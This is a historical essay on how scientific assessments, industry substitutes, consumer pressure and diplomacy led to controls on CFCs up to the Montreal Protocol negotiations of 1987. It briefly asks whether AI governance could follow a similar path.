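# The Montreal Protocol: how expert assessment, industry substitutes and the ozone hole produced CFC controls, and whether AI governance could follow the same course

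## The ozone problem and two ways rules get made

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the region of the stratosphere where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The first version required only partial cuts, but later revisions turned most of them into phase-outs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. According to NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency, world consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98% between 1986 and 2008. Permitted production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best known of these substances, ended in 2010 apart from a few very small exemptions.

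There is less agreement about why governments accepted all this. The popular explanation is the ozone hole, the severe thinning of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring, which scientists reported in 1985. Other explanations are a decade of quiet work by scientists and diplomats, or chemical firms' expectation that they could profit from selling replacements. The dispute now also matters to people who work on AI governance, because they often cite the treaty as a precedent. Some of them expect serious rules on AI only after a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes extreme future risks credible to leaders and the public. Whether the ozone case supports that expectation depends on who did what and in which order, and some of that is hard to follow without the chemistry.

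### What ozone does, and what CFCs do to it

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, O3. About 90% of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up. If the whole layer were compressed to the pressure at ground level, it would be about 3 millimetres thick. Sunlight constantly makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen (O2) into single atoms, which then attach to other O2 molecules. Other reactions constantly destroy ozone, and the layer's thickness depends on the balance between production and destruction.

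The ozone layer absorbs most UV-B, a form of ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts and weakens the immune system. The UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* (1999), which reviews ten years of expert reports, gives an early-1990s estimate that a lasting 10% loss of ozone would lead to 26% more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer. It also reports that half of the plants studied grew less under extra UV-B.

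Industrial chemists developed the first CFC in 1928 to replace the hazardous gases then used in home refrigerators, such as methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide. The new compound was not flammable or toxic. CFCs came into wide use in the 1950s, and manufacturers later put them into air conditioners, foams, solvents and medical products. Over half of production went to what UNEP calls "lower-value" applications, mostly spray cans of personal care products and pesticides, along with noisemakers, dust blowers and toys. Alternatives for these uses already existed, but nobody had much reason to look for them while CFCs were cheap and safe to handle.

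CFCs were safe to handle because they react with almost nothing, and the same property made them dangerous. Rain or chemical reactions remove many pollutants from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. Most ozone-depleting gases, as NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022) explains, undergo little or no chemical loss there, so they accumulate until air currents carry them into the stratosphere. At that height ultraviolet light is strong enough to break the molecule and free a chlorine atom. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, proposed in 1974 that this chlorine would attack ozone. The main cycle has two steps:

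Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

In the first step, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (O2) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, producing another O2 molecule and releasing the chlorine atom. Together, the two steps give the net reaction O3 + O → 2 O2, which removes one ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have formed another. The chlorine is a catalyst because it takes part in the reaction without being used up.

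The second step allows a single chlorine atom to destroy thousands of ozone molecules before a reaction with another gas breaks the cycle, and many thousands during its whole stay in the stratosphere, according to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*. Without that step, each atom would destroy only one ozone molecule and CFCs would matter little. With it, even quantities of CFCs that are tiny compared with the atmosphere can do serious damage to ozone.

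Over Antarctica, loose oxygen atoms are scarce in late winter, which slows the cycle described above. But reactions on the surfaces of icy high-altitude clouds produce large amounts of ClO. When sunlight returns, pairs of ClO molecules join and then split, freeing both chlorine atoms without needing loose oxygen. Ozone can then disappear at 2 to 3% a day. Early computer models left out these clouds and predicted a slow, worldwide thinning, so the hole surprised even people who had accepted the CFC theory for years.

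Chemists compare these gases by ozone-depleting potential, the harm a kilogram of a substance does to ozone relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs. NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* lists current values of 0.75 for CFC-12, the other common CFC, and 17 for halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that contains bromine. Among the main CFC substitutes, HCFC-22 scores 0.038, largely because HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) contain hydrogen and partly break down before they reach the stratosphere. HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) contain no chlorine or bromine and score zero, though many strongly warm the climate.

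### Why the harm outlasts the emissions

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, and CFC-12 has one of 102 years. A gas's lifetime is the time natural processes need to remove about 63% of it, so the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/lifetime). Fifty years after the last emission, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be in the air.

A freeze on emissions is therefore much weaker than it sounds. If B is the amount of gas in the atmosphere, E is yearly emissions and τ is the gas's lifetime, then B changes each year by E − B/τ. If E is held steady, B keeps rising until the yearly removal, B/τ, equals E. In the years before the treaty, CFC levels were rising by several per cent a year. If, for illustration, CFC-12 was rising by 4% a year, its yearly emissions must have equalled about 5% of the amount already in the atmosphere (4% for the growth, plus 1% to replace what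 nature removed). To stop the rise at once, emissions would have had to fall from 5% to 1%, a cut of about 80%. Halving them, as the 1987 treaty eventually required for the main CFCs, would only have slowed the growth. UNEP's projections likewise showed no peak in ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine until the 1992 revisions were included.

The measured decline has been slower still. Between 1993 and 2020, the level of CFC-11 fell by 16% and that of CFC-12 by 2.8%. If all emissions had stopped in 1993, the formula gives falls of about 40% and 23%. The difference comes from continued emissions, some from new production and some from old refrigerators, foams and stockpiles. A smaller source remains today because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*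 (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines leaks from this exempt use, which the treaty's drafters had assumed would be tiny.

The hole still opens every year. NOAA (2026) reported that this year's averaged 25 million square kilometres over its peak weeks, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its scientists attributed the size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, and estimated that the hole would have been even larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. By contrast, the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. One season is therefore a poor gauge of the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.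 Those dates come from a 2022 expert assessment; the full text of its successor, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

This arithmetic meant that a government in the mid-1980s that waited until it could measure the damage would by then have committed itself to much more. Scientists in 1985 could not yet clearly separate any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, but they could predict substantial losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, and a recovery that would take decades to centuries.

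### Why each country would rather others went first

CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so they do the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country releases them. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit with everyone. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the cuts to others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting a tonne of CFCs costs a country 10 and is worth 100 to the world, spread evenly over twenty similar countries. Each country gets 5 from its own cut, so cutting leaves it 5 worse off whatever the others do. If all twenty cut a tonne, each pays 10 and gets 100, which is better for everyone than no cuts. But each country does better still if the other nineteen cut and it doesn't, because it gets 95 and pays nothing.

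The result depends on the numbers. A country large enough to receive a quarter of the benefit would gain 25 from its own tonne, and would cut even if nobody followed. If a substitute brought the cost down from 10 to 4, all twenty countries would also cut on their own. The size of the main producers and the price of alternatives therefore affect how large the free-rider problem is, which is one reason to examine the chemical industry closely. Trade makes the problem worse, since a ban in one country can shift sales to factories in another. The problem also exists across time, because the people who pay for a cut this year will not live to see most of its benefits.

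### Experts, public attention and the policy window

Governments can get past these obstacles in at least two ways. In expert-driven governance, scientists, officials and firms lead the rule-making, with little public attention. In salience-driven governance, public attention and political pressure drive the rule-making. Salience is the attention the public and political leaders pay to an issue, and a salience shock is a discovery or event that suddenly raises it. Most real episodes contain some of each kind of governance, so the labels are useful only if we could use evidence to distinguish the two.

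If experts drove a step, delegates, agency staff and company scientists should be the first to change their positions, and they should do so after a new assessment, a cost estimate or a toxicity test on a substitute. The negotiating record should contain many arguments about model projections and which gases to count. The step would happen even if press coverage were flat or falling.

If public attention drove it, one would expect legislators, ministers, campaigners or shoppers to move first, soon after a jump in coverage, and on information that any newspaper reader also had. The rule itself may carry a trace. A ban on spray cans that leaves refrigerators and solvents alone looks like a response to public worry. (Though it is weak evidence taken by itself: spray cans were also a very large use of CFCs and among the easiest to replace, so an expert with a spreadsheet might have picked the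 same target.)

Firms can fall on either side. A company that drops CFCs because customers are boycotting its deodorant is responding to salience, but one that backs a treaty because it has a substitute to sell is not. Discoveries are ambiguous too. The ozone hole could have influenced the treaty by alarming voters, or by changing what atmospheric scientists told the delegates, with voters barely involved. The date of the discovery can't show which happened, so one has to find out who reacted to it.

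The political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to fit the two modes together. He interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy, and concluded in the 1980s that new policy needs three things, which develop mostly independently. People in power must recognise a problem, perhaps because an indicator worsens or something dramatic happens. Specialists must already have a workable solution, often one they have been refining for years. The politics must also be favourable, which depends on the public mood, who holds office and which interest groups object. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, and advocates who are ready have a short time to push a proposal through before it closes.

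On this model, a salience shock can make a problem undeniable and may shift the politics, but it can't produce a tested refrigerant or a draft treaty, which must already exist or arrive very quickly. A weakness of the model as history is that, once a rule has passed, one can nearly always find a problem, a solution and some favourable politics that came before it. The model also describes a single government, whereas a treaty needs policy windows to open in many capitals at about the same time. It is most useful for asking what was ready in each year and what was still missing.

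The ozone hole cannot explain the Vienna Convention, the framework under which governments later negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Governments adopted the convention in March 1985, and the paper reporting the hole appeared that May. The timing also complicates an expert-led account of the protocol. Its Article 6 provided for the standing assessment panels that now advise its members, and the members endorsed those panels only in May 1989, so any scientific advice that shaped the 1987 negotiations came from other sources.

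- June 1974: Molina and Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs threaten the ozone layer.
- 1976: The US National Academy of Sciences finds the hypothesis scientifically credible.
- 1977: UNEP launches a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer.
- 1978: The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans.
- 1981: WMO issues an international assessment, *The Stratosphere 1981*.
- 1982: Representatives of 24 countries meet in Stockholm to begin work on an ozone convention.
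- March 1985: Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets up cooperation but no cuts.
- May 1985: British Antarctic Survey scientists publish their discovery of the ozone hole.
- 1986: WMO, NASA and other bodies publish the assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*.
- September 1987: Governments agree the Montreal Protocol, with a freeze and later a halving of the main CFCs.
- 1988: The International Ozone Trends Panel publishes its report.
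- January 1989: The Montreal Protocol takes effect.
- May 1989: The treaty's members, meeting in Helsinki, endorse the assessment panels.
- June 1990: The London revisions turn the CFC cuts into a phase-out and create a fund for developing countries.
- November 1992: The Copenhagen revisions bring the phase-out dates forward and add controls on HCFCs.

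## The spray-can scare and the first CFC bans, 1974–1980

Americans were arguing about the ozone layer before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1970 and 1971 a few chemists, including Harold Johnston of the University of California, warned that a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would leave nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone through a catalytic cycle much like chlorine's. UNEP credits the aircraft dispute with making protection of the ozone layer a public issue. The dispute also brought government money into stratospheric research and gave chemists an estimate of harm that they could compare other pollutants with.

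In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets when they worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could start a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades. Scientists thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Senate testimony by the former chief US negotiator (Benedick, 2005).

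In a June 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a large source of chlorine. They calculated that the two main CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the air. The atmosphere then held about five years' worth of production, but if emissions stayed level, it would eventually hold 10 to 30 times as much. The CFCs would then release chlorine atoms about as fast as a supersonic fleet would have added nitrogen oxides, and an existing estimate put the fleet's damage at 6% of the ozone layer. Chlorine also looked more efficient at destroying ozone, because chlorine monoxide reacts with free oxygen atoms six times faster than nitrogen dioxide does.

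All this was calculation, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland also pointed out that they had considered only reactions between gases, since almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on solid particles in the stratosphere. (That gap turned out to matter a great deal over Antarctica.)

### The boycott

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) notes that the paper attracted little publicity until September 1974, when the two chemists presented it at a national meeting of the American Chemical Society. They worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and held a press conference, where they warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They also called for a boycott and a ban on CFC hairsprays, deodorants and household pesticides. Two experts had thus set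 out to create public alarm before most of their colleagues had made up their minds.

The scare spread quickly. In November 1974 NRDC petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of household goods, to ban CFC sprays. In February 1975 a character in *All in the Family*, a popular television comedy, blamed spray cans for destroying the ozone layer. That June Oregon passed a ban that would take effect in 1977, and S. C. Johnson, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using CFCs. By S. C. Johnson's account, one industry executive urged the company to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Three more large firms followed in July. Makers of CFC-free sprays also began using public worry to take customers from rivals. By August they were running advertising campaigns against CFCs, according to the timeline in *How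 the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025).

Americans bought about 2.4 billion aerosol cans a year in this period. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a 41% fall before any federal ban took effect.

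Shoppers were only partly responsible for the move away from CFC sprays. Oregon's ban had begun by then, federal agencies had announced that they would act, and sprays without CFCs were cheaper. Accounts also often exaggerate how much of the change came before the federal ban of 1978. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) write in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that almost every American company had already switched by then, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 300 million pounds of CFCs for 1977.

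### What DuPont promised

DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1972 it invited other producers to discuss the ecology of the gases, and 19 companies went on to set up a joint research fund. But once Molina and Rowland's hypothesis threatened sales, DuPont argued for delay. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company lobbied Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* went further and reportedly suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

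Along with the request for time came a promise. In April 1975 a DuPont representative told a committee of Nevada legislators that the company would withdraw the products if studies showed that they harmed ozone, as the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record. In June the company repeated the pledge in a *New York Times* advertisement. If reputable evidence showed a health hazard, it read, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". (The wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, but it matches other accounts.)

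In its pledge, DuPont did not specify a level of depletion, a deadline, or who would decide which evidence was reputable. The pledge cost the company nothing in 1975, and it did not give up CFCs until the late 1980s. Still, DuPont had publicly admitted that CFCs would have to be withdrawn if the theory held up, which narrowed the later argument to whether the theory was correct.

DuPont later defended its position by arguing that any depletion would be gradual, while the research would take only a short time. This argument overlooked how new the problem was. The air held only about five years' worth of CFC production, so three more years at the same rate would have increased the stock by more than half.

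### Regulation on less than proof

Federal agencies moved more slowly than Oregon or S. C. Johnson and paid more attention to scientific advice. A government task force concluded in June 1975 that CFC emissions were "a legitimate cause for concern", but made the decision depend on a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. CPSC followed the task force's recommendation the next month and rejected NRDC's petition by three votes to two.

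In a September 1976 report, the Academy estimated that if emissions continued at the 1973 rate, the world would eventually lose between 2 and 20% of its ozone, with 7% the best guess. The loss would begin at about 0.1% a year and reach 3.5% after 50 years, according to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*. The Academy accepted the chemistry but advised the government to put off regulation, as the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* also records. The agencies accepted the chemistry too, but in October they proposed to phase out CFC sprays anyway, and CPSC reversed itself and granted the petition.

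The final order came in March 1978. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays by 15 October 1978, manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and interstate shipments had to end by 15 April 1979. The order exempted asthma inhalers and a few other products that officials considered essential. CPSC estimated that the ban would eliminate about 60% of US CFC emissions. It also expected consumers to save money, because sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less.

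Meanwhile, in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress gave EPA a duty that extended beyond spray cans. Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* explains that the agency had to sponsor research, report back and regulate dangers to stratospheric ozone. EPA had to act on a substance if its administrator judged that the substance "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, and that this effect may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare.

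Each part depends on what a sensible person would expect, so a credible model could satisfy it. Nobody had to show that ozone had already declined or that anyone had already fallen ill. The chemical industry argued that regulators should wait for measurements of significant depletion. But when models were predicting an eventual loss of about 15%, they implied that only about 2% of the ozone had already gone, and UNEP noted that existing technology could not directly detect so small a change. Requiring measured depletion would therefore have ruled out early action.

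The agencies based the aerosol ban on laws other than the amendments, chiefly the one that gave EPA new powers over toxic substances. The amendments mattered more afterwards, because they still required EPA to study and report on CFCs when newspapers had lost interest.

Other countries copied the ban on sprays. Sweden announced one in December 1977 and began enforcing it in June 1979. Norway and Canada followed, though Canada was still relying on voluntary cuts in late 1978 while it drafted its rules. These measures covered the largest single use of CFCs, but not refrigeration, foams or solvents.

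### The European cap

Western Europe accounted for about a third of world emissions, roughly the same share as the United States. In March 1980 the European Community decided that its members should not increase their capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, and should cut the use of both in aerosols by 30% from 1976 levels by the end of 1981.

Capacity is the most that factories could produce, which can be more than their actual output. Under the decision, a plant that could make 100,000 tonnes a year but made only 65,000 (invented numbers) could raise its output by 54%. The aerosol cut loosened the cap further, because every tonne that no longer went into spray cans freed capacity for foams, refrigeration or export.

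The Community's cut required little change. German aerosol makers had already agreed in 1977 to make the same 30% reduction, from the same baseline, by 1979, two years before the Community's deadline.

European governments were also less convinced by the science. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) contrasts a new, more alarming American estimate with a British government report that called such estimates doubtful. European producers also had a commercial reason to oppose controls. Companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for sprays while American demand collapsed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market because of the unilateral US ban.

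Comparing the United States with Europe helps show what effect public attention had. European companies also had substitutes, since they filled the cans they sold in America without CFCs, but they kept using CFCs at home. Lower prices had not been enough to make American firms switch before 1974, partly because the main alternative propellants, hydrocarbons, are flammable. The boycott, helped by the threat of regulation that came with it, is the best candidate for what changed in the United States in 1974 and 1975. Public attention seems to have brought a cheap and available change forward by several years, but there is much less evidence that it could force an expensive one.

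### Why the campaign stalled

EPA had expected to decide during 1979 whether to regulate refrigerators, air conditioners and other uses. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, studied these uses for the agency and found that all the controls then feasible would slow the growth in emissions but not stop it. They would not affect car air conditioners or building insulation. Shoppers could choose a pump spray over an aerosol, but they could not yet buy a CFC-free refrigerator. DuPont's chemists had identified some possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all of them were too toxic or too costly.

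Press attention had also faded. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites the official UN history of the issue, which found very few stories about ozone depletion in leading US, British, Chinese and Soviet newspapers between 1977 and 1985. Maxwell and Briscoe date the decline in public interest to the end of CFCs in sprays. Many people probably thought the ban had dealt with the problem.

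World CFC emissions were roughly flat from 1975 to 1984, because producers found new customers, such as electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, about as fast as they lost aerosol sales. DuPont cited the lack of growth as a reason to wait for more research. But the ban could remove aerosol emissions only once, and Rand expected US production for other purposes to grow by 7% a year. If a country eliminates 60% of its emissions and the rest grow at that rate, emissions return to their original level in less than 14 years.

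Meanwhile, scientific estimates of eventual ozone depletion kept changing. In 1979 the Academy raised its best estimate from about 7% to 16.5%, assuming that emissions stayed at the 1977 level. If emissions kept growing by 7% a year, it estimated a 75% chance that the loss would exceed 30%. By early 1981 new measurements of reaction rates had lowered the constant-emissions estimate to about 10%, and the Academy's reports of the early 1980s lowered it to between 2 and 4%.

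The estimates could swing this much because the models combined the rates of well over a hundred reactions, and a better laboratory measurement of one important rate could change the result substantially. The Academy had also given wide ranges for the predicted ozone loss, 2 to 20% in 1976 and 5 to 28% in 1979. Even the low estimates of the early 1980s fell within the 1976 range. But politically, the best guess mattered more than the range. Members of Congress who opposed further controls used the Academy's 1982 report to argue against them, and by then campaigners who wanted to revive the alarm had to explain why the predicted loss kept shrinking.

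In October 1980, while the high estimate still stood, EPA proposed going further by freezing US CFC production at its current level, perhaps through tradable permits. It calculated that an immediate 70% cut in US emissions would reduce eventual ozone depletion only from 32% to 26% if the rest of the world adopted no controls. EPA therefore held back from deep cuts until other producing countries were ready to make them too. The Reagan administration, which took office three months later, had little sympathy even for the freeze.

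## Scientific assessments and the Vienna Convention, 1980–1987

EPA was reluctant to make deep cuts alone, so further action depended on diplomacy, and UNEP already had a small process under way. After launching its World Plan of Action in 1977, UNEP had set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, whose scientists usually met for a week each year and wrote a short summary of the research. In May 1981 UNEP's governing council decided to begin work on a treaty, and a working group of legal and technical experts held its first session in Stockholm the following January. Newspapers paid little attention, and for the next few years the people who kept working on the issue were mostly lawyers, agency staff and atmospheric chemists. The period is therefore a good test of what experts could achieve without much public pressure.

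The lawyers relied on the scientists from the beginning. For the Stockholm session the committee wrote *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981). It opened with the point that the ultimate test of the theory was whether anyone could detect long-term changes in ozone. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1983) records that by April 1983 the working group was asking the committee for advice on scientific and technical questions.

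### A convention without controls

Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft treaty to Stockholm. Its main text covered cooperation and left any limits on particular chemicals to annexes or protocols. This allowed governments to agree on the main text while still arguing about the limits, as they eventually did. In May 1984 UNEP's governing council told the working group to finish the convention as far as it could and to keep working on a "possible" protocol on CFCs, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985).

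Two groups of countries disagreed about what that protocol should contain. The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland made up the Toronto Group. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* explains that the group took its name from an informal meeting that Canada hosted. Its members wanted other countries to stop using CFCs in non-essential spray cans. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity and a partial cut in aerosol use. Each side was largely proposing the rules it already had at home, so its own plan would cost it very little compared with the other side's.

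Each side had sound objections to the other's plan, since a ban on sprays left other uses free to grow and the proposed cap left European factories room to expand. Better atmospheric science could not have settled the dispute, because much of it was about who should bear the costs. European producers were also very close to the governments negotiating for them. Benedick recalls that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that during the later protocol talks the Americans came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer.

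The Vienna conference ended on 22 March 1985 with a convention but no protocol. Under *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, members must take "appropriate measures" against human activities that cause, or are likely to cause, harm by changing the ozone layer. More specifically, they must exchange information and cooperate on monitoring, research, policies and future protocols. The convention contains no production limit, target or timetable. CFCs appear only in an annex, on a list of substances to study.

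Twenty-one countries initially backed the convention, and it did not take effect until September 1988, a year after governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol. UNEP later described the convention as a sign of "a global commitment" to address ozone depletion. This seems generous, because the treaty did not require any cuts. The convention's immediate value was procedural. One resolution in UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) kept UNEP as secretariat until the members first met. The countries had just failed to agree on controls, but in another resolution they asked UNEP to resume work on a CFC protocol, with the aim of adopting one in 1987.

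### One assessment in place of many

By this time a delegate looking for a scientific report to support a position could choose from several. The US National Academy of Sciences had been issuing one about every two years. Britain's environment department had published its latest in 1979, the European Commission had its own from 1981, and UNEP's committee wrote a summary every year. These reports differed in age, in the reaction rates they used and in their assumptions about future emissions. If one gave a lower figure than another, a diplomat could not easily tell whether the chemistry had improved or the writers had assumed slower growth in CFC use. The Academy's estimates also kept changing, so a government that disliked the latest figure could reasonably wait for the next.

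NASA organised a single assessment to replace this collection. Preparatory discussions took place in West Germany in June 1984, and work began that autumn, before the Vienna conference. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed. According to the report's opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, they held over 30 small meetings to draft the chapters, and 32 people then spent a week reviewing the drafts in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets. The resulting report, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, filled three volumes and, by Benedick's count, nearly 1,100 pages of text.

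Three American agencies sponsored the work along with WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. The Commission represented the countries most opposed to strict controls, so its sponsorship made the report harder to dismiss as American advocacy. The mixed group of contributors included Molina, Stolarski and Cicerone, who had helped start the argument, and a modeller from DuPont.

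*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* was probably the most useful chapter for negotiators. Harold Johnston, who had warned about supersonic aircraft 15 years earlier, led it with the chemist Frederick Kaufman. They drew up a standard set of scenarios instead of reviewing the published forecasts, which rested on too many different assumptions. They asked several groups to run the scenarios with the same reaction rates and sunlight data, but each group kept its own treatment of how air moves. Any remaining difference between the forecasts would then come from the models themselves.

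The simplest scenario assumed that the world would keep releasing CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1980 rate until the atmosphere reached a steady state. One-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single vertical column, gave an eventual ozone loss of about 5 to 8%. The basic version of DuPont's model gave the lowest figure, 4.9%, but Harvard's was close at 5.3%. Two-dimensional models, which add latitude, gave an average loss of about 9%, with 4% in the tropics, 14% near the poles and 9% in the temperate regions, where most of the negotiating countries were.

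Other runs included growth in CFC emissions and in gases such as methane and carbon dioxide, which offset some of the ozone loss. The loss after 70 years stayed below 3% if CFC emissions grew by no more than 1.5% a year, but it reached 10% and was still rising fast if they grew by 3% a year. Because growth compounds, emissions after 70 years are 2.8 times their starting level at 1.5% a year and 7.9 times at 3%.

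Johnston, Kaufman and their colleagues reported one estimate of the uncertainty, for which modellers ran the constant-emissions scenario many times, picking reaction rates at random from within their known margins of error. The average loss was 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. On an ordinary bell curve, that would leave about one chance in seven of no loss at all. The actual results were lopsided, with a long tail toward very large losses, which makes the same average more worrying. The panel thought that reaction rates and air movements together might make a forecast uncertain by a factor of four at best. It warned readers not to be unduly surprised if a 7% loss calculated in 1985 became 4% or 12% by 1988.

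That still left out anything missing from the models, and the panel thought nobody could quantify such omissions. One candidate was a reaction between chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride, which is very slow in the gas phase but had proved fast on the surfaces of laboratory equipment. It later turned out to be central to the ozone hole. The assessment also found no statistically significant worldwide trend in total ozone between 1970 and 1983, so the case for controls still rested on models whose makers openly doubted them.

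In February 1986 UNEP's committee condensed the science into a few pages, which negotiators received that December as the *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986). Its main forecast was again an ozone loss of less than 3% over 70 years if CFC releases grew slowly, which opponents of controls could cite as reassurance. But the summary also reported that production rose more than 7% from 1983 to 1984. Opponents could again answer that this only returned output to roughly its 1977 level. The assessment had moved much of the argument from chemistry to the future of the CFC market.

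### From the workshops to Würzburg

UNEP used 1986 to work through these questions before formal bargaining began. A steering committee arranged a two-part workshop and, UNEP reported, had countries and organisations prepare individual topics. In Rome in May, participants discussed production, demand and the cost of controls, but could not agree on some of the basic figures. They made more progress at Leesburg, Virginia, where they compared ways of regulating CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) dates that meeting to 8–12 September. Because the meetings were informal, delegates could explore options without committing their governments to them.

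Formal talks opened in Geneva in December 1986. At the second session, in Vienna in February 1987, the United States handed out an EPA analysis of how much ozone different controls would save. It came from one simplified model, and the other delegations could not check it. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, complained that European and American delegates went home with quite different predictions, and feared that some governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

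Within two months UNEP had brought seven scientists together in Würzburg, West Germany. Four were American, and the others came from Belgium, Britain and Norway. Their report, UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987), compares five models' results for the same set of control options. UNEP had developed these options with Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the negotiations. Lang's draft article on controls left the main numbers blank, and the modellers could now show delegates what effect different numbers would have.

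The table gives the CFC-11 emissions that the modellers assumed under five of the options. All five start at about 340 million kilograms in 1990.

| Controls in developed countries | Share complying | CFC-11 emissions in 2050 (million kg) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Freeze at 1986 level | 80% | 990 |
| Freeze at 1986 level | 100% | 834 |
| 25% cut | 80% | 901 |
| 50% cut | 80% | 844 |
| 50% cut | 100% | 657 |

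Emissions nearly triple under the first "freeze", partly because 20% of use in developed countries escapes the rules and keeps growing at an average of 2.5% a year. At that rate it grows about fivefold between 1985 and 2050 (1.025^65), so the uncontrolled fifth becomes as large as the whole original market. Developing countries add more, because in every case they are free to increase their use a great deal. By 2050, a freeze that every developed country obeys does slightly better on CFC-11 than a 50% cut that a fifth of them ignore. A delegate could see from this that bringing in more countries might help as much as deepening the cuts.

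The choice of which chemicals to control also mattered. If governments controlled only CFC-11 and CFC-12, emissions of CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, would grow about fivefold between 1990 and 2050. The scientists also tabulated ozone-depleting potentials so that negotiators could count different gases in one unit. Their two models gave widely different values for halon-1301, 8 and 11.4 times as harmful to ozone as CFC-11, but both were clearly too high to ignore.

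For the leaky freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the models projected ozone losses of between 6.1 and 10.2% by 2050. A true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs and halons kept the loss below 2%. Even the mildest forecast for the leaky freeze was more than three times the loss under the worldwide one, so delegates could see which policy did better without knowing which model was right. Governments had known since 1974 that CFCs might be dangerous, but they could not work out from that general warning whether to include halons or how much damage a holdout country would do.

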